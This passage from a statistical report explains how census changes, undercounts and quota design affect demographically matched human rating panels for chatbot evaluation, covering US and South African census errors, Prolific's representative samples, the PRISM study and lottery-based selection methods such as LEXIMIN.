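Noise in published tables matters little to most panel builders. Even a cell with only five places on a panel of 1,000 represents more than a million US adults, and small random additions and subtractions nearly cancel out in a number that large. Rounding wouldn't matter either. Microdata are more likely to be affected. The Georgetown centre says that adding noise is often the only way to release such detailed files, and Jarosz and colleagues expect public files to lose detail. If future files merge small ethnic groups or use wider age bands, researchers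 will have fewer joint tables to match.

The order soon delayed the ACS. On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it had no release date for the 2025 one-year estimates because it was still looking for methods that complied with the order. These estimates had come out in early September in the previous three years. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations that use census data, protested to the Commerce Secretary.

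The Bureau released the delayed estimates on 29 October. CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), from a data organisation in Connecticut, compared a sample of tables with small cells to those of the previous four years and found no conclusive evidence that data had disappeared. It checked which figures were available, but not whether they were accurate. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it aimed to publish the 2021–2025 five-year estimates in January 2027. Only one of those five years falls under the new rules, and the Bureau expects to complete the change by 2029.

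### The proposal for the 2030 census

The second decision is still a proposal, but it would do more harm to benchmarks than the ban on noise. In September the Census Bureau published a draft rule for the 2030 census, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026). The rule would stop the census from asking about race and ethnicity, and would leave millions of residents out of the count used to divide seats in Congress among the states. Schneider (2026), in *Millions wouldn't be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn't be gathered*, reports that those left out would be unauthorised immigrants and others without a green card (the permit for permanent residence), and that the form might ask about legal status.

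The government argues that the Constitution requires a count of the people who usually live in each state, and that usual residence involves an element of allegiance. It says the count should otherwise be colourblind, and that questions about race are irrelevant to the count and could distort it. It also expects the changes to make the census more efficient.

The ACLU (2026), the civil liberties organisation, replies that the Constitution calls for the "whole number of persons in each State" and that every census since 1790 has counted people where they live, whatever their citizenship. It adds that the rule would destroy data needed to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Vink makes the more practical objection that families that include someone the government means to exclude may not return the form, so the census would miss citizens as well. Vink also objects that the annual estimates would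 lose the new baseline for race and ethnicity that they get every ten years. The government concedes this last point in its own analysis, which states that leaving out the questions "would deteriorate the accuracy of the estimation method itself".

The draft rule covers questionnaires used to count the population, so the ACS, which is a sample survey, could presumably continue to ask about race. But the Bureau would weight the answers to population estimates based on the last full count by race, from 2020, and by the mid-2030s the ethnic shares in both the survey and the estimates could be very inaccurate. A benchmark that left out noncitizens without green cards would also be wrong for any panel meant to represent all US adults.

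The public comment period closed on 2 November. Hands Off Our Census (2026), a campaign against the proposal, counts 149,928 comments. The commenters included six former census directors, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). The Bureau had not issued a final rule by early December. It must send Congress the census topics by April 2027 and the exact questions by April 2028.

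Neither decision withdraws data that are already public, and the 2020 census remains available in full. A researcher who is building a US panel in December 2026 can use the following:

| What the panel has to match | Data to use |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, race and Hispanic origin | Latest annual population estimates |
| Education, income or citizenship | 2025 ACS one-year tables |
| Joint cells that no published table covers | 2024 ACS microdata |
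| Small groups or small areas | 2020–2024 ACS five-year tables |
| Party or religion | A recent probability survey |

### Countries with an old census, or none

Some countries have no census as recent as 2020. India last completed one in 2011, and its next is due to finish in 2027. The Democratic Republic of the Congo held its last in 1984 and Lebanon in 1932. The United Nations publishes population estimates by age and sex for these countries, based on the available surveys and records, so researchers can match a panel on those two traits. They usually can't match it on ethnicity or religion, which are sometimes what made a census too contentious to hold.

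Even a recent census may not record the trait a researcher wants to match. The French and German censuses don't ask about ethnicity, so a researcher who wants to compare ethnic groups there, as American studies do, has no official population shares to match. Country of birth is the usual substitute, but it doesn't identify members of ethnic minorities whose families have lived in the country for generations.

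International panels mostly do less matching. The PRISM project recruited participants in many countries, but Kirk and colleagues matched only the British and American samples to the census. The polling company Ipsos, which surveys dozens of countries online, matches its samples to census figures on traits such as age and gender. It warns, however, that its respondents in places such as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are more urban, educated or affluent than the general population, and that readers should treat the results as the views of the more "connected" part of the country. This approach seems sensible for rating panels too. A panel of young, English-speaking Kenyans in Nairobi can be informative about how people like them judge a chatbot, but matching it to Kenya's national totals for age and sex would not make it representative of Kenya.

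## What census undercounts and overcounts do to the result

Every census misses some people and counts others twice, so a benchmark can be wrong even if it covers the right people in the right categories. In the United States these errors differ by ethnic group, so a panel that matches census proportions will have slightly too few raters from some minorities. For most panels this has a tiny effect on the result, much smaller than the error from having only a thousand raters. It can matter for local counts, for errors that vary by age within a group, and in countries where the census had large errors.

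### How statisticians estimate the errors

Nobody has a perfect list of the population, so the US Census Bureau makes other estimates and compares the census with them. *Detailed Coverage Estimates for the 2020 Census Released Today* (2022) describes the Bureau's two methods.

One is the Post-Enumeration Survey. Interviewers visit a sample of homes and ask who was living there on census day, and the Bureau then looks for those people in the census records. Suppose the census correctly counted 900 people in a town, the survey found 800, and 720 people were in both. The census therefore caught 90% of the people in the survey (720 of 800). If it caught 90% of everybody else too, its 900 people are 90% of the town:

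$$\hat{N} = \frac{900 \times 800}{720} = 1{,}000$$

The census counted 900 of 1,000 people, an undercount of 10%. If it had counted 30 of those people twice, its total would have been 930 and the net undercount 7%, although it would still have missed 100 people.

Of the 1,000 people, 720 are in both sources, 180 only in the census and 80 only in the survey. The remaining 20 are the formula's estimate of how many people are in neither. That estimate depends on the assumption that people in the census are no more likely than others to be in the survey, but someone who avoids one official visitor may well avoid the next.

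Suppose the town really has 1,000 people, 800 of them easy to find and 200 hard to find. The census counts 95% of the first group and 70% of the second, and the survey counts 90% and 40%. The census still has 900 people and the survey 800, but now 740 are in both, so the formula gives a population of 973. That puts the undercount at 7.5% instead of 10%, because the two sources tend to miss the same people.

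The remedy is to apply the formula to each group separately, which in this example gives exactly 800 and 200. The Bureau does something similar for groups such as owners and renters, but, like a quota, its method can only separate people by recorded traits.

Matching mistakes usually have the opposite effect. If the Bureau failed to recognise 20 of the 720 matches, perhaps because of misspelt names, the formula would give 1,029 people and an undercount of 12.5%.

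The other method, demographic analysis, estimates the population without having to find people at home. The Bureau adds up births since 1945, subtracts deaths and adds net migration. For people aged 75 and over, it uses enrolment in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) calls this method close to a gold standard for the national total, but it is weak on ethnicity. For Hispanic children under five, its results range from a slight overcount to a 14% undercount, mainly because one version counts a baby as Hispanic only if the mother is, while another does so if either parent is. The official error rates for ethnic groups therefore come from the survey.

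The survey leaves out remote parts of Alaska and everyone in communal housing, such as nursing homes and college dormitories. The omission of dormitories probably explains why the survey and demographic analysis disagree about young adults, because the census had serious trouble counting students. *How Accurate Was the 2020 Census*, from the Population Reference Bureau, reports that the survey showed a 2.25% undercount of men aged 18 to 29, while demographic analysis showed a 0.1% overcount. For men aged 30 to 49, few of whom live in dormitories, the two methods gave similar undercounts of 3.05% and 3.2%.

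### The errors in 2020

The survey found almost no error in the 2020 national total. It estimated an undercount of 0.24%, with a standard error of 0.25 points, so the true figure could easily be zero. The errors for ethnic groups were larger, as the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases Estimates of Undercount and Overcount in the 2020 Census* (2022) shows:

| Group | 2010 | 2020 | Statistically significant change? |
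|---|---|---|---|
| Black, alone or with another race | 2.06% undercount | 3.30% undercount | No |
| Hispanic | 1.54% undercount | 4.99% undercount | Yes |
| American Indian or Alaska Native, on reservations | 4.88% undercount | 5.64% undercount | No |
| White and no other race, not Hispanic | 0.83% overcount | 1.64% overcount | Yes |
| Asian, alone or with another race | No error | 2.62% overcount | Yes |

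All the 2020 rates in the table differ significantly from zero at the 90% level, which means only that each rate's margin of error is smaller than the rate itself. The true undercount on reservations could therefore be much less or much more than 5.64%.

The National Academies' report says that the undercount of Black Americans has increased substantially since 2010, but the rise from 2.06% to 3.30% was not statistically significant in the Bureau's test. The evidence of an increase is much stronger for Hispanic Americans, whose undercount more than tripled. According to the survey, that increase came from people the census had missed altogether.

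The published margins cover only sampling error, so the real uncertainty is larger. In the 2020 survey, interviewers could not complete an interview at 17% of occupied homes, up from 4% in 2010. The share of people for whom the Bureau could not determine whether they matched a census record rose from 1.9% to 5.6%. The National Academies' report warns that some of the rates might not be distinguishable from zero if the margins included such problems.

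### The effect on an average rating

In the example of groups P and Q, P makes up 20% of the benchmark, and 40% of P and 30% of Q find the replies unacceptable. Suppose the census undercounted P by 5%, about the rate for Hispanic Americans, and counted Q correctly. For every 100 people counted, 20 belong to P, and they represent 20 / 0.95 = 21.05 actual people. P's true share is therefore 21.05 / 101.05, or 20.8%.

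If $u_P$ and $u_Q$ are the undercounts of the two groups, with an overcount entered as a negative number, the general formula is

$$w^* = \frac{w/(1-u_P)}{w/(1-u_P) + (1-w)/(1-u_Q)}$$

where w is P's share in the census and $w^*$ is its true share. The population average changes by the error in the share multiplied by the difference between the groups:

$$\Delta A = (w^* - w)\,D$$

In this case the error in the share is 0.83 percentage points and the groups differ by 10 points, so the average rises by 0.083 points, from 32.0% to 32.1%. The difference between the groups stays at 10 points because calculating it doesn't involve the groups' shares.

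A company with 1,000 raters would not notice a census error of 0.083 points. Even if the raters were a random sample, the margin of error on the 32% would be about 2.9 points, roughly 35 times the census error. The company would need about 1.2 million raters to reduce the margin to 0.083 points.

The average changes little under less favourable assumptions. If the census also overcounted Q by 1.64%, P's true share would be 21.1%, and the average would still round to 32.1%. Doubling P's undercount to 10% would bring the average to 32.2%. If every member of P objected to the replies and nobody in Q did, a 5% undercount of P would move the average by only 0.83 points. Census errors are therefore a poor explanation for any sizeable finding about the population average.

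The same calculation gives a similar result for a real group, Hispanic Americans, who were 18.7% of residents in the 2020 census. Correcting their number and the national total for undercounts and overcounts raises their share to about 19.6%, which adds nine places on a panel of 1,000. Using the table for all residents instead of the table for adults, the mistake described earlier, misallocates about twice as many places.

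### Whether newer figures repeat the errors

Few researchers match a panel directly to the 2020 count. They are more likely to use the annual population estimates or the ACS, and whether these repeat the census's errors depends on the year.

Starting in 2021, the U.S. Census Bureau combined three sources to form the base population for its estimates, because the pandemic had delayed the detailed 2020 census results. According to the Bureau's *Population Controls for the 2021 ACS*, the national total came from the 2020 census, the split by age and sex from demographic analysis, and the split by race and Hispanic origin from older estimates based on the 2010 census.

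This "blended base" avoided some of the 2020 errors. For example, the undercount of men in their thirties and forties had little effect on the national split by age and sex. The 2020 undercounts also had little effect on the ethnic shares, but those shares still reflected the smaller undercounts of 2010 and any errors that had built up over the following ten years.

The Bureau has now largely abandoned the mixture. Its 2025 estimates are the first to take race and Hispanic origin from the 2020 census, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Populations in All Age Groups Growing in the South* (2026). *2020 Modified Age and Race Census (MARC) File* (Jensen, 2025) describes how the Bureau prepared the census records for this use. The Bureau reassigned people who had chosen "Some Other Race." It also smoothed out a surplus of people at ages ending in 0 and 5, a sign that some ages were guesses,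 but neither step adds people the census missed.

The newest estimates therefore probably repeat the ethnic undercounts and overcounts of 2020 more fully than the previous ones did. But the Bureau seems to have kept some correction for age. Its new base has 73.8 million children for April 2020, about 700,000 more than the census counted, and smoothing is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The correction helps anyone who studies children, whom the census undercounts badly, but rating panels are mostly adults.

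Because the Bureau normally weights each year's ACS to the latest estimates, the 2025 tables should reflect the new base, and the 2024 microdata should reflect the old one. A researcher who needs both can take each ethnic group's share from the 2025 estimates and use the 2024 microdata only for the age or education mix within each group. Taking some groups' shares from one source and some from the other would mix the two bases.

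Reclassification probably matters more here than undercounting. About 28 million people, or 8.4% of the population, chose only "Some Other Race" in 2020, and nearly all of them were Hispanic. The estimates have no such category, so the Bureau assigned these people a race based on others in the household, neighbours or earlier records, and later used a statistical model for some of them. By comparison, the census missed a net 3.3 million Hispanic people, an undercount of 4.99%. If a panel lets raters choose "other" as their race, the estimates have no matching group, and the panel's builders would have to reassign those raters in a similar way or take their benchmark from the census itself.

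### Where the errors can matter

If a company estimates a number of people instead of a percentage, a census undercount makes the estimate too low by the same percentage as the count. Suppose the census counted 10,000 people on a group of reservations, and a rating panel finds that 40% of such people object to a chatbot's replies. The company would estimate that 4,000 people object. If the undercount there was 5.64%, the true population is about 10,600 and about 4,240 people object.

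The right correction is unknown for most places. The 2020 survey covered 114,000 households, enough to identify undercounts in six states and overcounts in eight (U.S. Census Bureau, *2020 Census Undercounts in Six States, Overcounts in Eight*, 2022), but the Bureau published no estimates for cities or neighbourhoods. Local errors can be larger than state or national ones. The overcount in Puerto Rico, which the survey measured separately, was 5.7% (U.S. Census Bureau, *In Case You Missed It*). If a census miscounts every group in a place by the same percentage, each group's share of the population there is still correct.

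Errors that vary by age within a group are more troublesome because they can change the difference between groups. In the earlier example, half of P is under 40, and 30% of them object to the replies, compared with 50% of older people. If the census missed 10% of the younger people and none of the older ones, the benchmark would show 47.4% of P as under 40. A panel matched to age within P would then estimate that 40.5% of P objects instead of 40%, and the difference from Q would be 10.5 points instead of 10.

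That is six times the effect on the average in the main example, but it is still small, and it required a 10% error in one age group. The surplus of young volunteers in the earlier example shifted the same figure by 6 points, so matching age within each group is worth doing even with an imperfect census.

The National Academies' report found that the 2020 US census generally undercounted Hispanic people under 50, especially renters, and overcounted White renters aged 50 and over. A benchmark taken straight from that census would therefore make both groups look slightly older than they are. If age shifts ratings in the same direction in both groups, the two errors partly cancel when a researcher subtracts one group's rating from the other's.

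### South Africa's 2022 census

South Africa is a much harder case. Statistics South Africa's *Post-enumeration Survey (PES) 2022* (2023) puts the net undercount at 31%. In allAfrica's *There are serious concerns about the reliability of the census data*, the demographer Tom Moultrie describes this as the highest the UN's population division has recorded.

The agency used the same matching formula. It estimated that the census had correctly counted 36.56 million people, that the follow-up survey accounted for 41.19 million, and that 24.11 million were in both. Its first estimate of the population in the survey's scope was therefore about 62.45 million. Of these people, 8.81 million were in neither source, so 14% of the estimate came from the formula alone, compared with 2% in the town example. If the formula's assumption fails, the error is much larger when both sources miss so many people.

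Unlike the US Census Bureau, the South African agency corrects its published census for the undercount. An undercount of 31% in every group would not change any group's share, but the rates differed, and the preliminary and final versions differed from each other:

| Population group | Preliminary undercount | Final undercount |
|---|---|---|
| Black African | 36.7% | 31.3% |
| Coloured (the official term for people of mainly mixed ancestry) | 44.9% | 28.7% |
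| Indian or Asian | 72.3% | 42.1% |
| White | 61.6% | 24.9% |
| Other | 65.1% | 59.5% |
| Whole population | 29.6% | 31.1% |

Every group's preliminary undercount rate is higher than the rate for the whole population, which would be impossible if the groups included everybody. This is probably because many census records had no population group, so the people in them counted towards the national total but not towards any group. The preliminary rates, such as 72% for Indian or Asian people, are therefore a bad guide to how much correction changed the published shares. Based on the final rates, correction raised the Indian or Asian share by about a fifth and lowered the White share by about 8%.

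The agency's margin of error for the national undercount also shrank from 1.6 points in the preliminary results to 0.01 points in the final ones. The smaller margin is not credible as a measure of the total uncertainty, because both results use the same survey of 840 small areas.

The age errors within groups are even larger. The final undercount was 57% for White people aged 65 and over and 18.5% for those in their twenties, so correcting for this nearly doubled the number of older White people relative to the younger ones. The South African Medical Research Council's *The 2022 South African Census* (2024) raised serious concerns about the published figures by age, sex and population group. Projections from earlier censuses suggest that the corrected numbers are too high by about 24% for Indian and 14% for White South Africans, and that the overall excess is mostly among people over 50.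 The government has acknowledged problems but does not consider the census a significant failure.

Even if the published number of White South Africans is 14% too high, the error would hardly affect a national average rating. They are about 7% of the published population, so if their ratings differ from everyone else's by 10 points, the average is off by about 0.1 points.

The difference between groups is more sensitive to these errors. Suppose that, in the published figures, 45% of White adults are 50 or over, and that people of that age object to a chatbot's replies 20 percentage points more often than younger people do. If the count of White adults is 14% too high and the whole excess is in the older group, the true share aged 50 or over is 37%. A panel matched to the published ages would then overstate White raters' rate of objection by about 1.5 points and shift the difference from other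 groups by the same amount. The next census is not due until 2031, so a researcher who compares these groups should calculate the result with both the census figures and population projections, and report both results if they disagree.

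## Setting quotas and group sizes

A benchmark gives P's share of the population, but the company still has to decide how many P raters to recruit and which of their other traits to control. These decisions usually matter far more than errors in the census. With 1,000 raters, the margin of error on the difference between P and Q can be 10 points or 6, depending only on how many raters come from each group.

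### Which traits to match

A quota on a trait changes the average rating only if the trait is related to the ratings and is over- or underrepresented among the volunteers. If the volunteers are too young but people of all ages judge the replies alike, an age quota slows recruitment without changing the average rating. The recruitment platform can usually provide the demographic make-up of its members in advance. Researchers need a pilot study or an earlier study of a similar task to find out which traits are related to the ratings.

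A panel that compares groups always needs a quota on the trait that defines them, since otherwise the number of P raters depends on who turns up. The next traits to consider for quotas are those that shift ratings within each group, such as age, which shifted them by 20 points in the earlier example.

*Chain of Alignment* (2024), a project on training models to follow the public's wishes, recruited Americans through Prolific to match US adults on gender, age and political party. The sample was close on age, with 35% aged 55 or over against 37% in the census. But it was whiter and less Hispanic than the country, 31% were Protestant compared with 46% nationally, and only 1% had no schooling beyond middle school, compared with 10% of adults. The participants were also more optimistic about AI than the public. That is the most worrying gap for a panel that judges AI outputs, and census data could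 not have corrected it because they don't cover attitudes to AI.

Quotas for education and religion would have narrowed some of these gaps. A quota for optimism about AI is also possible in principle, if a recent probability survey included the same question. But every extra quota makes the panel harder to fill, and there are too few willing volunteers to set one for every relevant trait.

### Separate or combined quotas

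Separate quotas set a total for each trait, such as 200 places for members of P and 700 for people under 40. Combined quotas set a number for each combination of traits, such as 100 places for members of P under 40. They would have prevented the error in the earlier panel, which matched both totals but got the difference wrong.

The drawback is that each added trait multiplies the number of cells. Adding four levels of education to 50 cells of age, sex and ethnicity would make 200 cells. A panel of 1,000 would then have an average of five raters per cell, and the proportional share for many cells would be less than one rater. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024), which is about choosing members of citizens' assemblies, mentions the compromise of combining some traits, such as gender and race, and setting a separate quota for income.

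The best compromise for comparing P with Q is probably to give each group its own quotas. The company combines group with age, because age matters most, and then sets education totals for each group from that group's benchmark. It doesn't have to cross education with age. This leaves some combinations uncontrolled, such as young graduates in P, but it gets each group's mix right on each trait separately.

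### Proportional or equal groups

Suppose each rater gives one verdict, and 40% of P and 30% of Q object, as before. The 95% margin of error on the difference is

$$M = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{n_P} + \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{n_Q}}$$

where $n_P$ and $n_Q$ are the numbers of raters from each group. The smaller group dominates this sum. With 100 P raters and 900 Q raters, the first fraction is about ten times the second, and even an unlimited supply of Q raters would only reduce the margin from 10.1 points to 9.6.

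The table compares four ways of dividing 1,000 places when P is 20% of the population. The last two columns describe the population average after weighting the groups back to 20% and 80%.

| P and Q raters | Margin on the difference | Margin on the average | Effective sample size for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 900 | ±10.1 points | ±3.1 points | 900 |
| 200 and 800 | ±7.5 points | ±2.9 points | 1,000 |
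| 350 and 650 | ±6.2 points | ±3.0 points | 910 |
| 500 and 500 | ±5.9 points | ±3.3 points | 735 |

If the true difference between two groups is 10 points, a panel with 100 raters from one group and 900 from the other has about a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The chance is about 74% with 200 and 800 raters, the census proportions, and 92% with equal groups. These figures treat the raters as a random sample of their groups, so they are best cases for volunteer panels.

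Equal groups make the estimate of the population average less precise, because the company has to count each P rater as 0.4 of a person and each Q rater as 1.6. By the standard formula for unequal weights (the square of their sum, divided by the sum of their squares), the 1,000 raters give about as much precision as 735 equally weighted ones. This adds only 0.4 points to the margin of error on the average, while the margin on the difference between the groups falls by 1.6. The design with 350 P raters and 650 Q raters gets most of that reduction and adds almost nothing to the margin on the average, so it seems the best choice for a company that needs both estimates.

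The trade-off is greater for smaller groups. If P were 5% of the population, a proportional panel would have 50 P raters and a margin of 13.9 points on the difference. With equal groups, the margin would still be 5.9 points, but the effective size for the average would drop to about 550.

Equal division makes comparisons imprecise when there are many groups. Five groups of 200 give a margin of about 9 points on the difference between any two groups. Thirty cells of 33 give about 23 points, which is too wide to detect most real differences between two cells. The image study by Rastogi and colleagues recruited 23 to 25 raters in each of its 30 cells, then excluded those who failed attention checks from the main results. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) used the same kind of design, and similar checks left 19 to 23 of the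 23 recruits in each cell. Cells this small are useful when combined into larger groups, such as all Black raters or all women. Researchers who need a fixed final number should recruit spare raters in every cell, because some cells may lose more raters than others.

Equal cells also affect which difference a researcher measures. Half of P is under 40, compared with three-quarters of Q. If the company recruits 250 raters from each combination of group and age, both samples have the same age mix, and it finds that 40% of P raters and 35% of Q raters object. This 5-point gap is the difference adjusted for age. To measure the raw difference, which is 10 points, the company can recruit 250 younger and 250 older P raters but 375 younger and 125 older Q raters, or keep the equal cells and weight the Q raters to match Q's actual age mix.

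### Why many ratings are not many raters

Most evaluations collect several ratings from each person, because asking one rater for 20 ratings is cheaper than recruiting 20 raters. The resulting dataset looks large, but a second rating from the same person adds less information than a first rating from someone new, because some people object to nearly everything and others to very little.

Survey statisticians have a standard way to calculate the loss. Let ρ be the correlation between two ratings by the same rater, and m the number of ratings per rater. If single ratings have variance $\sigma^2$, then the variance of one rater's average is

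$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big]$$

If the ratings were independent, the variance would be $\sigma^2/m$, so the bracketed term is the factor by which repeated ratings inflate it. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, this factor is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. If 50 raters give 20 ratings each, their 1,000 ratings give the same precision as about 208 independent ones. If half the raters are from P and half from Q, the margin on the difference is 12.9 points, compared with 5.9 points when 1,000 people give one rating each.

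One person's ratings are never worth more than 1/ρ independent ratings, or five when ρ is 0.2, however many that person gives. In the conversation study by Aroyo and colleagues, 123 raters each judged 350 conversations, giving about 43,000 ratings. If ρ were also 0.2 in that study, those ratings would be worth about 608 independent ones for estimating an average. A simple safeguard is to average each rater's ratings first and calculate the margin of error from those averages, which treats 50 raters as 50 observations.

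One rating per person is rarely the best use of money, because every new rater has to read the instructions. If adding a rater costs C and adding a rating costs c, the most precise average for a given budget comes from

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c} \times \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

If the company pays raters by time, with five minutes for the instructions and 30 seconds for each rating, a new rater costs ten times as much as a rating (C = 10c). With ρ = 0.2, the best number is then about six ratings per rater. Twenty would be best only if a new rater cost as much as 100 ratings.

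### Dividing a budget between items and raters

Researchers also have to decide how many raters should judge each item. A budget of 1,000 ratings could cover 1,000 items once or 50 items 20 times. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated this choice using data modelled on real sets of human ratings, including ratings of toxic comments and chatbot safety. They compared a model whose answers followed the human ratings with a slightly worse one, and checked which ways of dividing the budget reliably revealed the difference. On every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for at least one way of scoring the models. The smallest sufficient budget almost always involved more than ten raters per item, whereas evaluations commonly use between one and five.

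The best split between items and raters per item depends on the score. Korn and Welty (2026), summarizing this work in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend more items if the goal is to match the majority vote, and more raters per item if the goal is to capture the range of opinion. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found an even greater need for raters in an earlier simulation. With 1,000 items and a score based on average error, it took at least 25 raters to tell two models apart.

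*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), however, cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that, with a large budget, it can be better to rate new items than to collect more ratings of old ones. This result depends on particular assumptions about choosing the better of two options, so it doesn't directly contradict the simulations.

The early simulations treated every rating as coming from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. One of their datasets has about 108,000 social media comments, which people had rated in batches of 20. When the researchers resampled the ratings without regard to batches, they needed 500 ratings to tell two models apart by their agreement with the majority. When they kept the batches together, they needed 2,500. This fivefold increase is close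 to the 4.8 calculated above for 20 ratings per person. The match is partly luck, because the study tried only a few budget sizes and some other scores needed only twice as many ratings. Keeping the batches together also raised the best number of raters per item, from 9 to 20 by one score.

All of these studies are about telling two models apart, and the 2026 paper leaves demographic groups to future work. Its lesson about repeated ratings should carry over, but the best way to divide ratings between people and replies when comparing groups depends on the quantity being estimated. To estimate the average difference between P and Q over everything a chatbot produces, the company should spread the ratings over many people and many replies. If every rater judges the same 20 replies, the result applies only to those replies.

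Counting the replies that most of P rejects requires more P raters on each reply. If 70% of P objects to a reply, a majority of five randomly chosen P raters will still accept it 16% of the time, compared with 5% for a majority of 15. A proportional panel with 15 raters per reply would have only about three from P.

### Prolific's "representative sample"

Many researchers leave these decisions to a recruitment platform. Prolific offers "representative samples" of the United States and Britain for its normal fee, with a minimum of 300 people. The standard version uses combined quotas for five age bands, two sexes and five ethnic categories, which makes 50 cells.

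Prolific first gives each cell one place, then divides the remaining places in proportion to each cell's census population. The first step ensures that no cell is empty, but it over-represents small cells. In Prolific's example, a cell with 0.2% of the population gets at least one place in a sample of 300, although its proportional share is 0.6. If Prolific follows its description literally, an ethnic category with 60% of the population would get 160 of the 300 places instead of 180, and one with 3% would get 17 or 18 instead of 9. Researchers who want a population average should therefore check the sample against the benchmark and weight it if necessary, even when every place is full.

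Next, Prolific opens the study to its members, who fill the places mostly on a first-come, first-served basis. People who check the site often are therefore more likely to get in than others in the same cell. Researchers can't combine the representative sample with Prolific's other filters, except to block particular people or those who took part in earlier studies. A company that wants a representative panel of chatbot users would have to screen for them inside its own study, and the resulting panel would no longer match the population quotas.

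Most samples are at least 90% full after 48 hours. The researcher can then drop the age limits on all unfilled places, so a place for an Asian woman in her thirties becomes open to Asian women of any age. Prolific may also move some places to another sex or ethnic category to keep the overall totals close.

This last step can distort the comparison the researcher wants to make. The unfilled places are in the cells with the fewest available volunteers, which for many minorities are probably the cells for older people. If younger members of the same group take those places, the group has the right total but is too young, as P was in the earlier example.

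Prolific calculates the "accuracy" of a finished sample as the percentage of demographic requirements met. Each place in the standard sample has three requirements (age, sex and ethnicity), so a sample of 1,000 has 3,000. In Prolific's example, 900 people meet all three requirements of their original places, 80 meet two and 20 meet one, for a total of 2,880, or 96%. The company expects most samples to reach 95% or more.

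The score is the share of the raters' traits that match the places they filled. It doesn't measure how closely their opinions match the population's, and it can be high even when one group has a serious gap. Suppose a panel of 1,000 should have 120 Black raters, 40 of them aged 55 or over, and younger Black raters fill all 40 of those places. Only 40 of the 3,000 requirements (three per rater) fail, so the score is 98.7%, but the panel has no Black raters aged 55 or over.

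Prolific's standard US sample divides people into White, Mixed, Asian, Black and Other, categories based on recommendations from Britain's statistics office. It has no quota for Hispanic people, so their number depends on who volunteers. A study that compares Hispanic raters with others needs its own quotas. Prolific also doesn't match samples on education or socio-economic status, although it plans to add both.

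### What happened in PRISM

In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues used Prolific's representative samples for the PRISM project. They planned for 300 people each in the American and British samples but ended up with 386 and 341. Cyberattacks had interrupted some participants, and Prolific gave their places to others before they came back to finish.

The team then checked the samples against census tables that combined age, ethnicity and gender. It excluded people who had withheld these details, whose gender the census didn't record, or who didn't have an equal number of conversations of each type. This left 297 Americans and 283 Britons. The American sample had too many White and middle-aged people, and too few in a category that combined Hispanic, Indigenous, Middle Eastern and other participants. Kirk and colleagues attributed some of the mismatch to Prolific, which they said matched the totals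 for each trait but not for combinations of traits. Prolific's current description of its sampling does include combinations.

To improve the match, the researchers removed people from overrepresented cells. They calculated how many people each cell should have in a sample of 300, then drew that number, or took everyone available if there were too few. This could not fill gaps, such as the lack of any Asian women aged 45 to 54. The samples shrank to 230 Americans and 243 Britons, with each group's share within about 7 percentage points of the census. The British sample still had too few people aged 65 and over, and the American one still had too many White people.

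Kirk and colleagues warn that a sample trimmed this way may match the census better on three traits but represent the population worse on everything else. The smaller sample also gives less precise estimates. A group with 12% of the population would have about 28 of the 230 places, and even if those 28 people were a random sample, the margin of error on a percentage near 50 would be more than 18 points. Weighting can correct the same imbalances without discarding anyone's ratings, so trimming is hard to justify if the ratings have already been collected.

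The researchers also tested how the choice of panel could affect users. They repeatedly drew small panels from each country's sample, picked the model each panel rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited other people. In the American data, smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. Panels of 100 White people seemed to choose at least as well for the whole sample as mixed panels of 100, but chose worse for people who weren't White.

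### Choosing raters by lottery

Organisers of citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary residents meet to recommend policy, face a similar problem. They invite thousands of randomly chosen people, and typically 2% to 5% respond. The volunteers differ from the public, for example by being better educated, so the organisers use quotas when choosing a panel from them. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) aimed to meet the quotas while giving each volunteer as equal a chance of selection as possible.

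The LEXIMIN method assigns a probability to each possible panel that meets every quota. It sets these probabilities to make the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as high as possible, then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on. It then draws one panel at random using these probabilities.

In an invented example, eight people volunteer for a panel: one young woman, one older man, three young men and three older women. The panel needs one woman and one man, one of them young and the other older. The young woman can only serve with the older man, while any of the three older women can serve with any of the three young men, so there are ten possible panels. If the organiser picks among these with equal probability, the young woman has a 10% chance of serving and each older woman has a 30% chance. LEXIMIN gives the panel of the young woman and the older man a probability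 of 25% and splits the rest among the other nine panels so that all eight people have a 25% chance.

Flanigan and colleagues used data from ten real assemblies and found that, in nine of them, an earlier method gave some volunteers almost no chance of being chosen. The largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, an average chance of 6.4%. The volunteer least likely to be chosen had a chance of at most 0.03% under the earlier method, compared with 2.6% under LEXIMIN.

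LEXIMIN also has weaknesses. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) explains that it raises low selection chances without limiting high ones, so people can gain a lot by pretending to have a rare trait. The temptation is greater on a platform that pays for each task than in an assembly. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) point out that the lottery usually contains only a few different panels. Using 86 real selection problems, they removed the quotas for one trait at a time and calculated how often panels would still meet them by chance. For quite a few traits, the probability was zero under existing methods such as LEXIMIN, because none of their few panels met the removed quotas. Their alternative picks any valid panel with equal probability. It did better on traits without quotas but, as with the eight volunteers, gives people less equal chances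 of selection.

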